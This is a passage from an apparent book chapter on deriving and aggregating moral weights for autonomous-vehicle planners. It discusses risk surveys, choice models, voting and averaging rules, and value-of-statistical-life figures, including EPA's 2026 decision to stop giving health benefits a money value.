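Krügel and Uhl (2024) tested preferences about risk directly, in an article also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. They showed 1,807 people, a representative sample of the German population, a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could slide the car left or right in 99 steps. Krügel and Uhl told them that a collision was very unlikely, that it became more likely the closer the car came to either neighbour, and that it would kill everyone involved. Red bars showed the two collision probabilities. The middle position minimised the overall chance of a crash, so anyone who cared only about avoiding collisions should have left the car there.

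When each neighbouring car held one person, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one neighbour had more passengers, they moved the car away from it, accepting a higher overall chance of a crash to make a crash with many victims less likely. With five passengers on one side and one on the other, the fitted trend puts the car about nine steps further from the fuller vehicle than with one on each side. Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable (p = 0.088). Every crash was fatal, so the cyclists' greater vulnerability couldn't have been the reason for any extra room.

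This method comes closer to measuring a weight than the Moral Machine does, because participants look for a point of balance. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would stop where one more step away from the fuller car prevents as many expected deaths on that side as it adds on the other. If participants had known the probability of a crash at each step, researchers could have used the stopping point to calculate how much weight they gave each life. But participants had only bars to go by, so the study shows that people trade probability against severity, but not at what rate.

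Some participants had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car, and they placed it much as the others did, accepting extra risk to themselves for the sake of strangers. To check that this wasn't a misunderstanding, Krügel and Uhl invited about 100 people back, and 92 percent correctly said that the middle was safest for the car. The participants' willingness to accept risk surprised them because a well-known 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians but didn't want to buy one. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this "social dilemma" may be milder when only small risks are involved. However, they asked where the car should drive, not which car people would buy, and the reluctance in 2016 was strongest about buying.

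Krügel and Uhl then repeated the exercise abroad in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), with almost 11,000 participants in eight countries from different cultural zones. The vast majority in every country did not simply minimise the probability of an accident, and preferences were very similar across the zones.

The contrast with the Moral Machine's three clusters is smaller than it seems, because those clusters differed most over age, status, gender and fitness, none of which appeared in the German study's pictures. People in different countries may agree fairly well on how to weigh the chance of a crash against the number of victims, and still disagree about whether a victim's age matters. If so, the TUM planner, which ignores age and status, would be easier to configure for the whole world than one that ranks people by such traits. But views on numbers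 also varied by culture in the Moral Machine, where users from more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group.

### Weights from 89 people in the Netherlands

Gros and colleagues set out to produce weights that a car could use, as part of building an ethical goal function. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78 percent of them students, and excluded two who failed the attention checks. Each participant read 24 scenarios and, for each, chose one of two actions for the car, or neither. The actions differed in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage.

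The team fitted a multinomial logit model, which gives every level of every attribute a coefficient. An option's utility, U, is the sum of its coefficients plus a constant, and the model predicts the probability that a participant chooses option A:

P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(neither))

Unlike AMCEs, these coefficients share a scale, so they imply rates of exchange. The team estimated them separately for "critical" scenarios, where the victim suffers severe injury or death, and "non-critical" ones, where the victim suffers minor injury or none. The table gives some coefficients for critical scenarios.

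| Attribute | Milder or preferred level | Coefficient | Worse level | Coefficient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury | 0.45 | Death | −0.70 | 1.15 |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress | −0.99 | Severe trauma | −1.54 | 0.55 |
| Victim's responsibility | Fully responsible | 0 | Not responsible | −1.89 | 1.89 |
| Victim's age | 80 or over | 0 | 20 to 49 | −1.77 | 1.77 |
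| Legality of the car's action | Fully legal | 0 | Severe violation | −1.87 | 1.87 |
| Environmental damage | Minimal | 0 | High | −0.60 | 0.60 |

Every option in a critical scenario involved either severe injury or death, so severe injury was always the lesser harm, and its positive coefficient does not mean that participants wanted the car to injure people. Adding the same amount to the coefficients for severe injury and death would not change the choice between A and B, so only the gap of 1.15 between them matters for that choice. With everything else equal, the gap implies that about 76 percent of people would choose the injury over the death. The positive sign becomes dangerous if an engineer copies 0.45 into a planner that also considers options without any injury, because the planner would then treat a severe injury as a benefit.

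Because of the gaps, the goal function can score a death above a severe injury. Suppose the car can either kill a pedestrian who ran into the road without looking or severely injure one who was using a crosswalk. If the options are otherwise the same, the first scores −0.70 and the second 0.45 − 1.89 = −1.44, so the car would kill the first pedestrian. It would also let someone die rather than run a red light to reduce the death to a severe injury, since running the light scores 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42. Yet all the participants said that physical harm should always be considered, and 21 percent said that legality never should be.

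These figures may not represent what participants wanted, because many of the estimates were highly correlated. In the critical model, 13 pairs of coefficients had correlations above 0.8, so their effects could barely be separated. Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several coefficients before testing how well the model predicted choices. The accuracy they report, 63.8 percent on choices the model had not been fitted to, is therefore for a simpler model with about 14 coefficients for each type of scenario, not the full set in the table.

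A coin toss would get 50 percent, so 63.8 percent is a modest improvement. No single set of weights could have come near 100 percent, because it has to predict the same choice for everyone and the participants often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people chose A and B about equally often, two randomly selected participants would agree on about 65 percent of scenarios, and the best single set of weights could predict at most about 77 percent of choices. Gros and colleagues regard this as honest moral disagreement rather than bad data, and compare it to the disagreement people live with in democracies. They also say that their weights represent this group of students, not society.

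The most consequential part of the goal function is a priority rule that it applies before using the coefficients. If one option involves no injury or a minor one, and the other involves severe injury or death, the car takes the less harmful option regardless of everything else. The coefficients matter only when both options fall into the same group. Gros and colleagues added this rule by hand because physical harm had dominated people's choices in a small pilot study. In the main survey, they also kept severe and minor injuries out of the same scenario because they expected participants to ignore the other attributes otherwise. As a result, the main survey couldn't have shown that the rule was wrong.

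The rule is plausible, but it creates a strange boundary. Combined with the published coefficients, it makes the car run a red light to turn a severe injury into a minor one, but not to turn a death into a severe injury. A legislature couldn't change this by adjusting the weights alone. It would have to ask the engineers to move the boundary or remove the rule.

### Whether people would choose the same way again

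A survey is a poor source of value weights if people would answer it differently next week. The Moral Machine data doesn't show whether they would, because there are 26 million possible dilemmas and a user almost never sees the same one twice. The average effects stayed nearly constant from the first dilemma in a session to the thirteenth, but individuals may still have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the average the same.

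Gros and colleagues repeated a scenario to test consistency, but the main consistency figure they report is a "switching rate". Participants changed between the available options from one scenario to the next 55.82 percent of the time. Gros and colleagues take this as evidence that people were paying attention to the trade-offs, but someone who tossed a coin between A and B would switch about half the time, so the rate doesn't show whether people would repeat their choices. Some participants doubted that they would. Many felt unsure about how to treat a victim's age or responsibility, which have two of the largest gaps in the table. An alpha of 0.29 doesn't separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within them. The distinction matters because better questions might reduce a person's inconsistency but wouldn't remove a real moral dispute.

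The way researchers present a scenario can also affect the answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues compared simple drawings with 3D animations. People who watched the animations gave more importance to physical damage and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car. But *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with text and found broadly comparable results for trolley-like dilemmas. Perhaps the format matters little when people choose which of two groups should live, and more when they have to decide which considerations are relevant.

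In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked professional ethicists and members of the public to judge drivers in everyday traffic rather than in life-and-death choices. Some participants read text and others watched simulated video. The format had mixed effects, but the driver's character consistently had a strong influence on judgments, while breaking a traffic rule or causing a collision had less robust effects. People think better of a driver who is rushing an injured passenger to hospital than of one who is speeding while drunk, even if both put others at the same risk, whereas the TUM planner's risk terms would give both drives the same score.

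## How different people's weights are combined into one set

People who answer the same survey disagree, but a car needs one policy. Analysts fit a model to each person's choices to get that person's weights, then put everyone's weights on a common scale. They can then average the weights into a single set, which a planner can load like any other. Alternatively, they can keep the individual models and combine their outputs by vote for each decision, but then the vote becomes part of the decision procedure.

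### Three groups and two manoeuvres

In the earlier example, a car must choose between manoeuvre A, which is riskier for its passenger, and manoeuvre B, which is riskier for a cyclist. With the passenger's weight fixed at 1, the car takes A if the cyclist's weight is above 1.75 and B if it is below. If three groups of equal size give the cyclist weights of 1, 1 and 10, the mean is 4, so a car that uses the mean takes A. But two of the three groups prefer B, so B would win a vote. How far each group's weight is from 1.75 makes no difference in a vote, whereas one group with an extreme weight can outweigh two with moderate ones when the mean is used.

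Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the third group's true weight is 3, an honest report makes the mean 1.67, and the car takes B. The group prefers A and can get it by reporting any number above 3.25. If it reports 10, the other groups can't get B even by reporting zero, because the mean would still be 3.33.

If three groups choose weights of 1, 1 and 10, the median is 1, and the third group can't change that by overstating its weight. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, favour the median partly for this reason. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that all voting rules that never reward lying about a single number are generalised medians, assuming each person has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it (summarised in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, 2019).

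When only one weight is open, the median also agrees with majority voting. The choice between any two manoeuvres depends on which side of a switching point the weight falls, and a majority is always on the same side as the median person. With three or more harms, this agreement can fail because the median answers can be inconsistent with each other. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people compare environmental harms. By the median answers, clearing an acre of forest is as bad as using 200 gallons of gasoline, and a gallon of gasoline is as bad as two bags of trash, so an acre should equal 400 bags. But the median answer when people compare acres with bags directly is 300, even though each person's answers are consistent.

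### A system built from 1.3 million people's answers

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, carried out all the steps with 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 23 features, including how many characters of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. For each person, they fitted a list of weights, β, so that outcome *x* has the score β·x. The model adds random noise to the scores, because people don't always choose consistently. The probability that a person prefers *x* to *z* is

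P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as *x* pulls ahead.

Ideally, all 1.3 million models would vote on every dilemma, but a car has only a split second in an emergency, so the team averaged the models' weights in advance. Because of the noise, the averaged model produces a distribution of rankings of the available options. The team applied a voting rule to this distribution, treating the rankings as votes.

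Voting rules often disagree, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters here. Option *a* "swap-dominates" option *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. In their model, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking, will select that option or tie it for first. This covers most familiar rules, including plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking. The car can therefore choose the option with the highest average score without holding an election. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the approach to dominance based on majorities, but leaves open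 how to stop voters from manipulating the result.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the voting rule is applied to rankings generated by the averaged model, not by the 1.3 million people. In the three-group example, the averaged model gives a cyclist a weight of 4, so all of these rules would select A even though two of the three groups prefer B.

For the Moral Machine data, this seldom made a difference. The team estimated what a Borda count over the individual models would have chosen in 3,000 test cases, and the averaged model agreed in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. However, the estimated votes came from models of people, each fitted to about 14 answers, rather than from the people themselves. When a person gives fewer answers than there are weights, many sets of weights can fit those answers equally well. In a simulation with 20 features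 and 30 answers per person, the fitted models led to the right collective choice only 74.6 percent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people.

The approach has worked better on a smaller scale. In a version for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models of their preferences predicted about 90 percent of their choices.

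### What Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems settle

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet three conditions and still produce a consistent collective ranking for every possible set of individual rankings. The method must rank one option above another if everyone does, and its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. It also must not simply copy one person's ranking.

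Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose a car has three possible manoeuvres with the following risks, and each of three equal-sized groups of voters cares about the risk to only one of the parties.

| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Pedestrian's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre X | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Manoeuvre Y | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
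| Manoeuvre Z | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The group that cares about the passenger and the group that cares about the pedestrian both prefer X to Y. The passenger and cyclist groups prefer Y to Z, and the cyclist and pedestrian groups prefer Z to X. Whichever manoeuvre the car takes, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

Arrow's theorem does not show that every way of combining weights is unfair or inconsistent. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options. Majority voting also can't produce cycles when only one weight is undecided, because the majority sides with the median person. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging either, since averaging uses the sizes of people's weights and not just their rankings. In the example, the averaged weights are equal, and the three manoeuvres tie.

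John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives the best formal argument for averaging. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and society's, obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. In a planner that uses a weighted sum of harms, adding up people's utilities is the same as adding up their value weights. The theorem holds only if everyone uses the same probabilities, but the car's predictor supplies those.

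Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much each person should count, because its axioms leave the unit of each person's utility arbitrary. Analysts could multiply all of the third group's weights by ten without changing any choice the group would make, but its influence on the average would grow tenfold. The mean of 4 came from fixing every group's weight for the passenger at 1, and other conventions represent the same groups just as accurately.

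| How the three groups' weights are combined | Cyclist's weight relative to the passenger's | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with the passenger's weight fixed at 1 | 4 | A |
| Mean, with each group's two weights adding up to 1 | 1.75 | Tie |
| Mean, with the cyclist's weight fixed at 1 | 1.43 | B |
| Geometric mean | 2.15 | A |
| Median | 1 | B |

In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (2016), Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues argue that the result of combining people's weights shouldn't depend on the units or on which harm serves as the reference. This counts against the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean and the median both meet this requirement, but they lead to different manoeuvres.

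Fixing the passenger's weight at 1 means assuming that everyone cares equally about passengers and that the third group cares ten times as much about cyclists. Fixing the cyclist's weight instead means assuming that everyone cares equally about cyclists and that the third group cares little about passengers. A choice experiment can't show which assumption is right, since both imply the same choices, so deciding whose preferences are stronger is a value judgment. Farzulla (2026) similarly argues in *The Axiom of Consent* that when people get a say in proportion to their stake in a decision, researchers have to defend the scale used to compare those stakes.

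The system built on Moral Machine data makes this judgment implicitly. It assumes the same amount of noise in everyone's choices, so a person who chooses consistently gets larger weights, and therefore more influence on the average, than someone with the same priorities who wavers. That consistency may reflect strong conviction or just care in answering.

How analysts divide up the harms can also affect the result. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, analysts split a harm into two parts, which three people weight at 2 and 1, 1 and 2, and 1 and 1. The median for each part is 1, so the whole harm counts for 2. If the analysts had asked about the whole harm, the answers would have been 3, 3 and 2, with a median of 3. Gros and colleagues' survey separated physical from psychological harm, so taking medians of its participants' weights could cause the same problem.

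### How averaging treats minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied averaging in a population made up of a majority and a minority, with identical weights within each group. They represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If dilemmas are spread evenly over all directions, the minority's share of wins in disputed cases is

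(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

A proportional method would let a minority of 30 percent win 30 percent of disputes. Under averaging, the minority's share shrinks as it disagrees more with the majority, from about 26 percent when the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart to about 13 percent when they are 150 degrees apart.

The worst of these figures don't apply to a planner that weighs only harms. The angle exceeds 90 degrees only if one group counts something in an outcome's favour that the other counts against it, such as staying in lane. With harms alone, that can't happen if nobody regards an injury as a benefit, so the minority's loss is modest. Minorities also do better under averaging than under the obvious alternatives. If the two groups voted on each decision, the minority would lose every dispute, and Feffer and colleagues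 acknowledge that the same happens if analysts take the median of each weight.

This advantage disappears when people answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true weights. So if the groups reach a stable outcome, where neither would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, no stable outcome exists.

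In the example with manoeuvres A and B, by contrast, the minority gained by exaggerating. The difference arises because the choice of scale also affects who can manipulate the average. With the passenger's weight fixed at 1, a group can report as large a weight for the cyclist as it likes. If every report must have length 1, the third group can't raise the combined weight above 1.71, however much it favours the cyclist, and the car takes B.

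Moral Machine users had little reason to exaggerate, since their answers didn't control any cars. A regulator that announced it would use a survey to set real weights couldn't count on the same honesty. If the survey were online, the regulator would also have to stop people from answering under several identities, a risk that Conitzer and colleagues raise.

Choosing a person at random and applying that person's weights to everyone is both proportional and safe from strategic answers. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have found this "randomized dictatorship" unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. They also doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and suggest that people need to discuss their differences as well.

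### Ruling out policies instead of choosing one

Averaging and voting both produce a winner, even if some people find it intolerable. In a September 2026 paper, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask instead which options a society can consent to. Each voter scores every option and marks the ones they find acceptable. The method then returns a set of options, which may include all of them or none. An option can fail for any of three reasons:

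- **Insufficient support:** too few voters accept it. The required share depends on the application.
- **Harm to a minority:** a cohesive group strongly objects. For example, 20 percent of voters can block an option if they all reject it and all prefer the same options to it, and those options make up more than 80 percent of the list.
- **A decisively better alternative:** some voters reject it, although there is another option that everyone accepts.

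A majority threshold addresses the first problem but can leave minorities exposed. The "disapproval veto core", which applies only the minority principle, can let through options that hardly anyone accepts. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an "approval-weighted veto core", which compares the number of voters who object to an option with the number who accept it. If 20 voters object and 80 accept, the objectors' blocking power is 20/80, or 25 percent, so they can block options in the bottom quarter of their ranking. If the objectors outnumber those who accept, they can block any option. A final filter based on pairwise comparisons addresses the third problem.

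To test these methods on Moral Machine data, the team treated 137 countries as voters and fitted 24 weights to each country's answers. The team ran 60 elections in which the options were 100 random policies, each with its own 24 weights. The data didn't show which policies each country found acceptable, so the team generated the approvals. In half the elections, each country approved its top 20, 30 or 40 percent of policies. In the other half, it approved policies that matched its choices in most of the dilemmas on which it had a strong opinion.

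| Method | Elections in which it selected a policy that most countries reject | Median support for its least accepted selection | Average number of selected policies that at least one country rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 of 60 | 52% | 27 |
| Disapproval veto core | 60 of 60 | 28% | 34 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 of 60 | 61% | 26 |
| Approval-weighted veto core with final filter | 0 of 60 | 100% | 0 |

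The full method selected only policies that all 137 countries accepted, and every election included at least one. But in half of the elections, a policy only had to be better than most of 100 random policies to count as acceptable. Fitting one set of weights to each country also hid disagreements within it, so a minority found in every country had no voter to object on its behalf. The data barely tested minority protection, because even the plain majority threshold never selected a policy that a minority was entitled to block. By contrast, the same threshold selected such policies in 37 of 60 elections based on a survey of 301 people about who should receive a donated kidney.

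Dong and colleagues leave the final choice among the accepted options to a later decision. A regulator could use the accepted set as a limit and let manufacturers or owners choose within it, which might ease the conflict between social consensus and user choice in the TUM planner. But whoever draws up the list of options would have a lot of power. A group can block a policy only if it prefers a large enough share of the listed options to that policy, so a minority could not block a bad policy if enough worse ones were added to the list.

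## How governments put a money value on harm

A regulator that doubts surveys about imaginary crashes could use the money values that governments have attached to deaths and injuries for decades. Officials use these values to decide which road improvements and safety rules are worth their cost. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value of preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk.

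Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $1,420 to remove the risk, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death:

VSL = payment / reduction in risk = $1,420 / 0.0001 = $14.2 million

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year, gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. Each person in the group has put a price only on a small gain in their own safety, not on being killed.

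### From wages and surveys to one number

Until about 1980, US agencies used a much lower figure called the "cost of death", which consisted mainly of the victim's lost earnings and came to a few hundred thousand dollars. Ford used one such official figure in a 1973 analysis of car fires. In *W. Kip Viscusi on how the US government assigns monetary value*, Merrefield interviewed Viscusi, the economist whose work replaced the cost of death. Viscusi recalls that in the early 1980s the White House budget office rejected a rule on hazardous chemicals in the workplace because its costs exceeded its benefits. He reran the analysis with a VSL of several million dollars in place of the cost of death. The benefits grew tenfold, and the White House approved the rule the day after receiving the new analysis. The predictions and the method of comparison had not changed, so the new value alone reversed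 the decision.

Viscusi derived his figure from wages. If a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death pays $900 more than an otherwise similar job, workers who take it accept $900 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $9 million. Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort and other ways, so economists use statistical models to isolate the part of pay associated with danger. Some studies follow workers who change jobs, to avoid comparing cautious people with bold ones.

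The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains how its economists turned such studies into an official value. They found 15 that used a complete national count of deaths at work, and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 prices. They excluded two because their estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, seemed implausibly high, and four more because of their methods or because they covered only particular groups. Including the two high estimates would have raised the average by about 40 percent, to $12.7 million, but the median only from $9.05 million to $9.76 million. So the choice between mean and median, which decided whether the car took manoeuvre A or B in the three-group example, also affects official values.

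The department updates the figure with a formula:

VSL_T = VSL₀ · (P_T/P₀) · (I_T/I₀)^ε

P is the price level, I is real earnings, and ε is the percentage by which the VSL rises when earnings rise by 1 percent. The department sets ε at 1. It previously used 0.55, and some newer studies estimate it at above 1.4.

Wage studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, and many may not. The results also come from people with jobs, but the department applies them to children and pensioners. Surveys avoid both problems, because researchers can question anyone and state the risk exactly. But the answers are hypothetical, and the amounts people give often don't rise in proportion to the risk. If people would pay $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 but only $600 to remove one twice as large, the first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and the second $3 million.

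Surveys can also compare kinds of death. Viscusi asked people how many car deaths would be as bad as a given number of deaths from bladder cancer. They rated a cancer death about 20 percent worse than a car death because of the illness that precedes it. The Department of Transportation, however, assigns every prevented death the same value, regardless of the person's age or income or the nature of the risk.

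### Injuries and the assessment of a safety rule

For injuries, the department multiplies the VSL by a fraction that depends on the person's worst injury. The fractions come from research on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. Each fraction represents the share of a typical victim's remaining QALYs that the injury takes away.

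| Level on the injury scale | Fraction of the VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

These fractions are a ready-made harm scale that, unlike the TUM planner's, separates deaths from serious injuries. Suppose one trajectory carries a 2 percent risk of killing a cyclist, and another carries a 15 percent risk of a level 3 injury to the passenger. On the TUM scale the expected harms are 0.02 and 0.15, so a planner that minimised total risk would endanger the cyclist. With the official fractions the expected harms are 0.02 and 0.016, so the planner would endanger the passenger instead.

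To assess a rule, analysts predict how many deaths and injuries it will prevent, assign them a money value, and compare the total with the rule's cost, which for a hypothetical braking standard might be $200 million a year.

| Prevented each year | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | $14.2 million | $142.0 million |
| Serious injuries | 40 | $1.49 million | $59.6 million |
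| Minor injuries | 500 | $42,600 | $21.3 million |
| All | | | $222.9 million |

The benefits exceed the cost by about $23 million. Analysts can also convert the injuries into equivalent deaths, for a total of 10 + 4.2 + 1.5 = 15.7, and divide the cost by that total to get the break-even VSL, $12.7 million. The department also asks for high and low estimates. Its 2016 range, scaled up to the current figure, runs from about $8 million to $20 million. The braking standard would cost more than its benefits are worth at the bottom of that range, and also at about $11.7 million, the value that Fortune (2026) says the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been using. The department tells officials not to treat its figure as a line between justified and unjustified rules, which is good advice when the margin is this thin.

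In a car that compares only injuries, the dollar figure cancels out and only the fractions affect its choices. The dollar figure matters once the car also counts time and comfort, as the TUM planner does. If a supplier valued a passenger's time at $20 an hour, ten seconds would be worth about 5.6 cents. At $14.2 million per death, the car could add a risk of death of about 4 in a billion to save those ten seconds.

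### Why British values are lower

The UK's Department for Transport values the prevention of a road death at between £2 million and £3 million, less than a third of the American figure at recent exchange rates. The British figure is lower even though it adds medical costs and lost output to what people would pay to reduce their risk. Americans earn more on average, but not three times as much, and much of the remaining gap probably comes from the method. The British figure is based on a 1997 survey of 167 people, which officials have updated for economic growth. Researchers asked participants what they would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury and what risk of death they would accept to avoid it, then combined the two answers. Surveys of this kind tend to produce lower values than wage studies.

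British health officials use a different measure, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on new treatments, compares the cost of a treatment with the QALYs it provides. In December 2025 the government announced that NICE's usual limit would rise from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. American wages imply a much higher value for a year of life. The abstract reproduced in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026) gives Viscusi's latest estimates as $600,000 to $800,000 per year, more than ten times the top of NICE's range.

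The two numbers measure different things. Viscusi's measures how much of their own pay people give up to live longer. NICE works within a health budget set by others, so money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care, and its limit is meant to reflect what that care would have achieved. A car has no such budget. If its designers borrowed a value one-tenth as large from the health service, the car would take ten times as much risk to save the same ten seconds, for reasons unrelated to roads.

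### EPA takes health benefits out of the sum

For decades, EPA had predicted how many deaths and illnesses an air pollution rule would prevent and converted them into dollars. Most of the benefits came from cutting ozone and fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. In January 2026, in the economic analysis for a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop giving money values to the benefits of reducing either pollutant, which changed the result of its calculations even though it hadn't chosen a new value for anything.

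EPA gave several reasons. Its earlier analyses had often relied on single estimates, which it said gave the public "a false sense of precision". It argued that the effects had become more uncertain as the air became cleaner. It particularly distrusted a shortcut that multiplies each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, because the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the local chemistry and how many people live nearby. It also questioned whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets national standards. The agency said it would resume once it was confident in its models, but set no date.

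Until then, it would report pollution in tons. The turbine analysis describes the diseases that the pollutants can cause, but doesn't estimate how many people will get them. It still gives costs in dollars, with a net saving to industry of $34 million to $87 million over eight years at a 3 percent discount rate. It also says that some of its cost estimates may be too high.

In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson, a specialist in cost-benefit analysis at Harvard, objects that measuring pollution in tons gives almost no information about health. Robinson argues that leaving the benefits out in the meantime encourages people to think they are zero, and that officials would learn more even from a range as wide as $500 million to $1 billion. Given the deep cuts to EPA's staff and budget, Robinson also expects the temporary arrangement to last. Viscusi called the change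 "irresponsible" in the interview with Merrefield, and pointed out that even the old cost-of-death method always gave a life some value.

The turbine rule changes emissions very little, but the same approach would greatly change the analysis of larger rules. In 2024, EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Robinson reports EPA's estimates for 2032 as about $590 million in costs, over $22 billion in benefits and at least 2,000 deaths prevented. At $11.7 million per death, the value of preventing about 50 deaths would equal the cost. An analysis that gave health benefits no dollar value would record the standard as a loss of about $590 million.

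Even some critics of the old estimates reject the new approach. Susan Dudley, who directs a centre for regulatory studies at George Washington University, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* that EPA exaggerated the benefits, partly by assuming the worst whenever it was unsure, but that it should have corrected the estimates instead of removing them. Resources for the Future, a research institute, answers the agency point by point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, noting that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for years and that the turbine analysis has only six lines on the uncertainty of its costs. Whether uncertainty can ever justify leaving out a harm is a separate question about estimating risks.

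EPA's defenders say the change affects less than it seems to. In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, an agency spokesperson said that declining to give a money value doesn't mean ignoring people's health. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, doubted that the change would alter the outcome of any rule, because in recent years the agency had used its money values mostly to win support. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) adds that presidential orders, which courts don't enforce, require these analyses, and that Congress told EPA to set most air pollution limits without weighing costs against health benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs at all when setting the national air quality standards.

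Viscusi nevertheless expects courts to overturn the change as arbitrary. In *EPA's many rollbacks of pollution protections ignore the value of lives saved*, written for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, Haggag (2026) cites rulings against agencies that gave uncertain benefits no value. Haggag also quotes a 1990 law that forbids EPA to value benefits at zero by default. But that law led to EPA's overall reviews of the Clean Air Act and may not govern the analysis of individual rules.

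By late 2026, EPA had applied the approach well beyond turbines. Haggag's list of actions whose health effects EPA did not estimate includes the repeals of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and of tighter mercury limits for coal plants. In September, EPA also repealed greenhouse gas standards for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the vehicle and power plant repeals, together with a proposed weakening of other vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. It values the health benefits lost from the power plant repeal alone at more than double the savings EPA estimated.

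The 2024 particle standard is still in force. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld it in June 2026. Removing the money value of health can skew a cost-benefit calculation, but the standard was less exposed to that change because the law treats protecting health as a priority rule, which does not depend on the calculation.

A car's weighted sum would have the same weakness. In the example of the two manoeuvres, dropping the cyclist's risk from the calculation leaves totals of 0.010 for A and 0.003 for B, so the car takes B no matter how high the regulator has set the cyclist's weight. Cyclists could see a published weight of zero and protest, but if the software stops estimating their risk, the published list can still show a weight of 2. A weight supplier therefore also needs control over which harms the procedure must count.

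The EPA case also bears on the neutrality claim. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (The Regulatory Review), the law professor Caroline Cecot argues that refusing to give large benefits a money value "is not a neutral choice" when the costs still have one. President Trump left in place the order that requires agencies to compare costs and benefits, so the procedure appeared unchanged to outsiders.

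### Income, price and age

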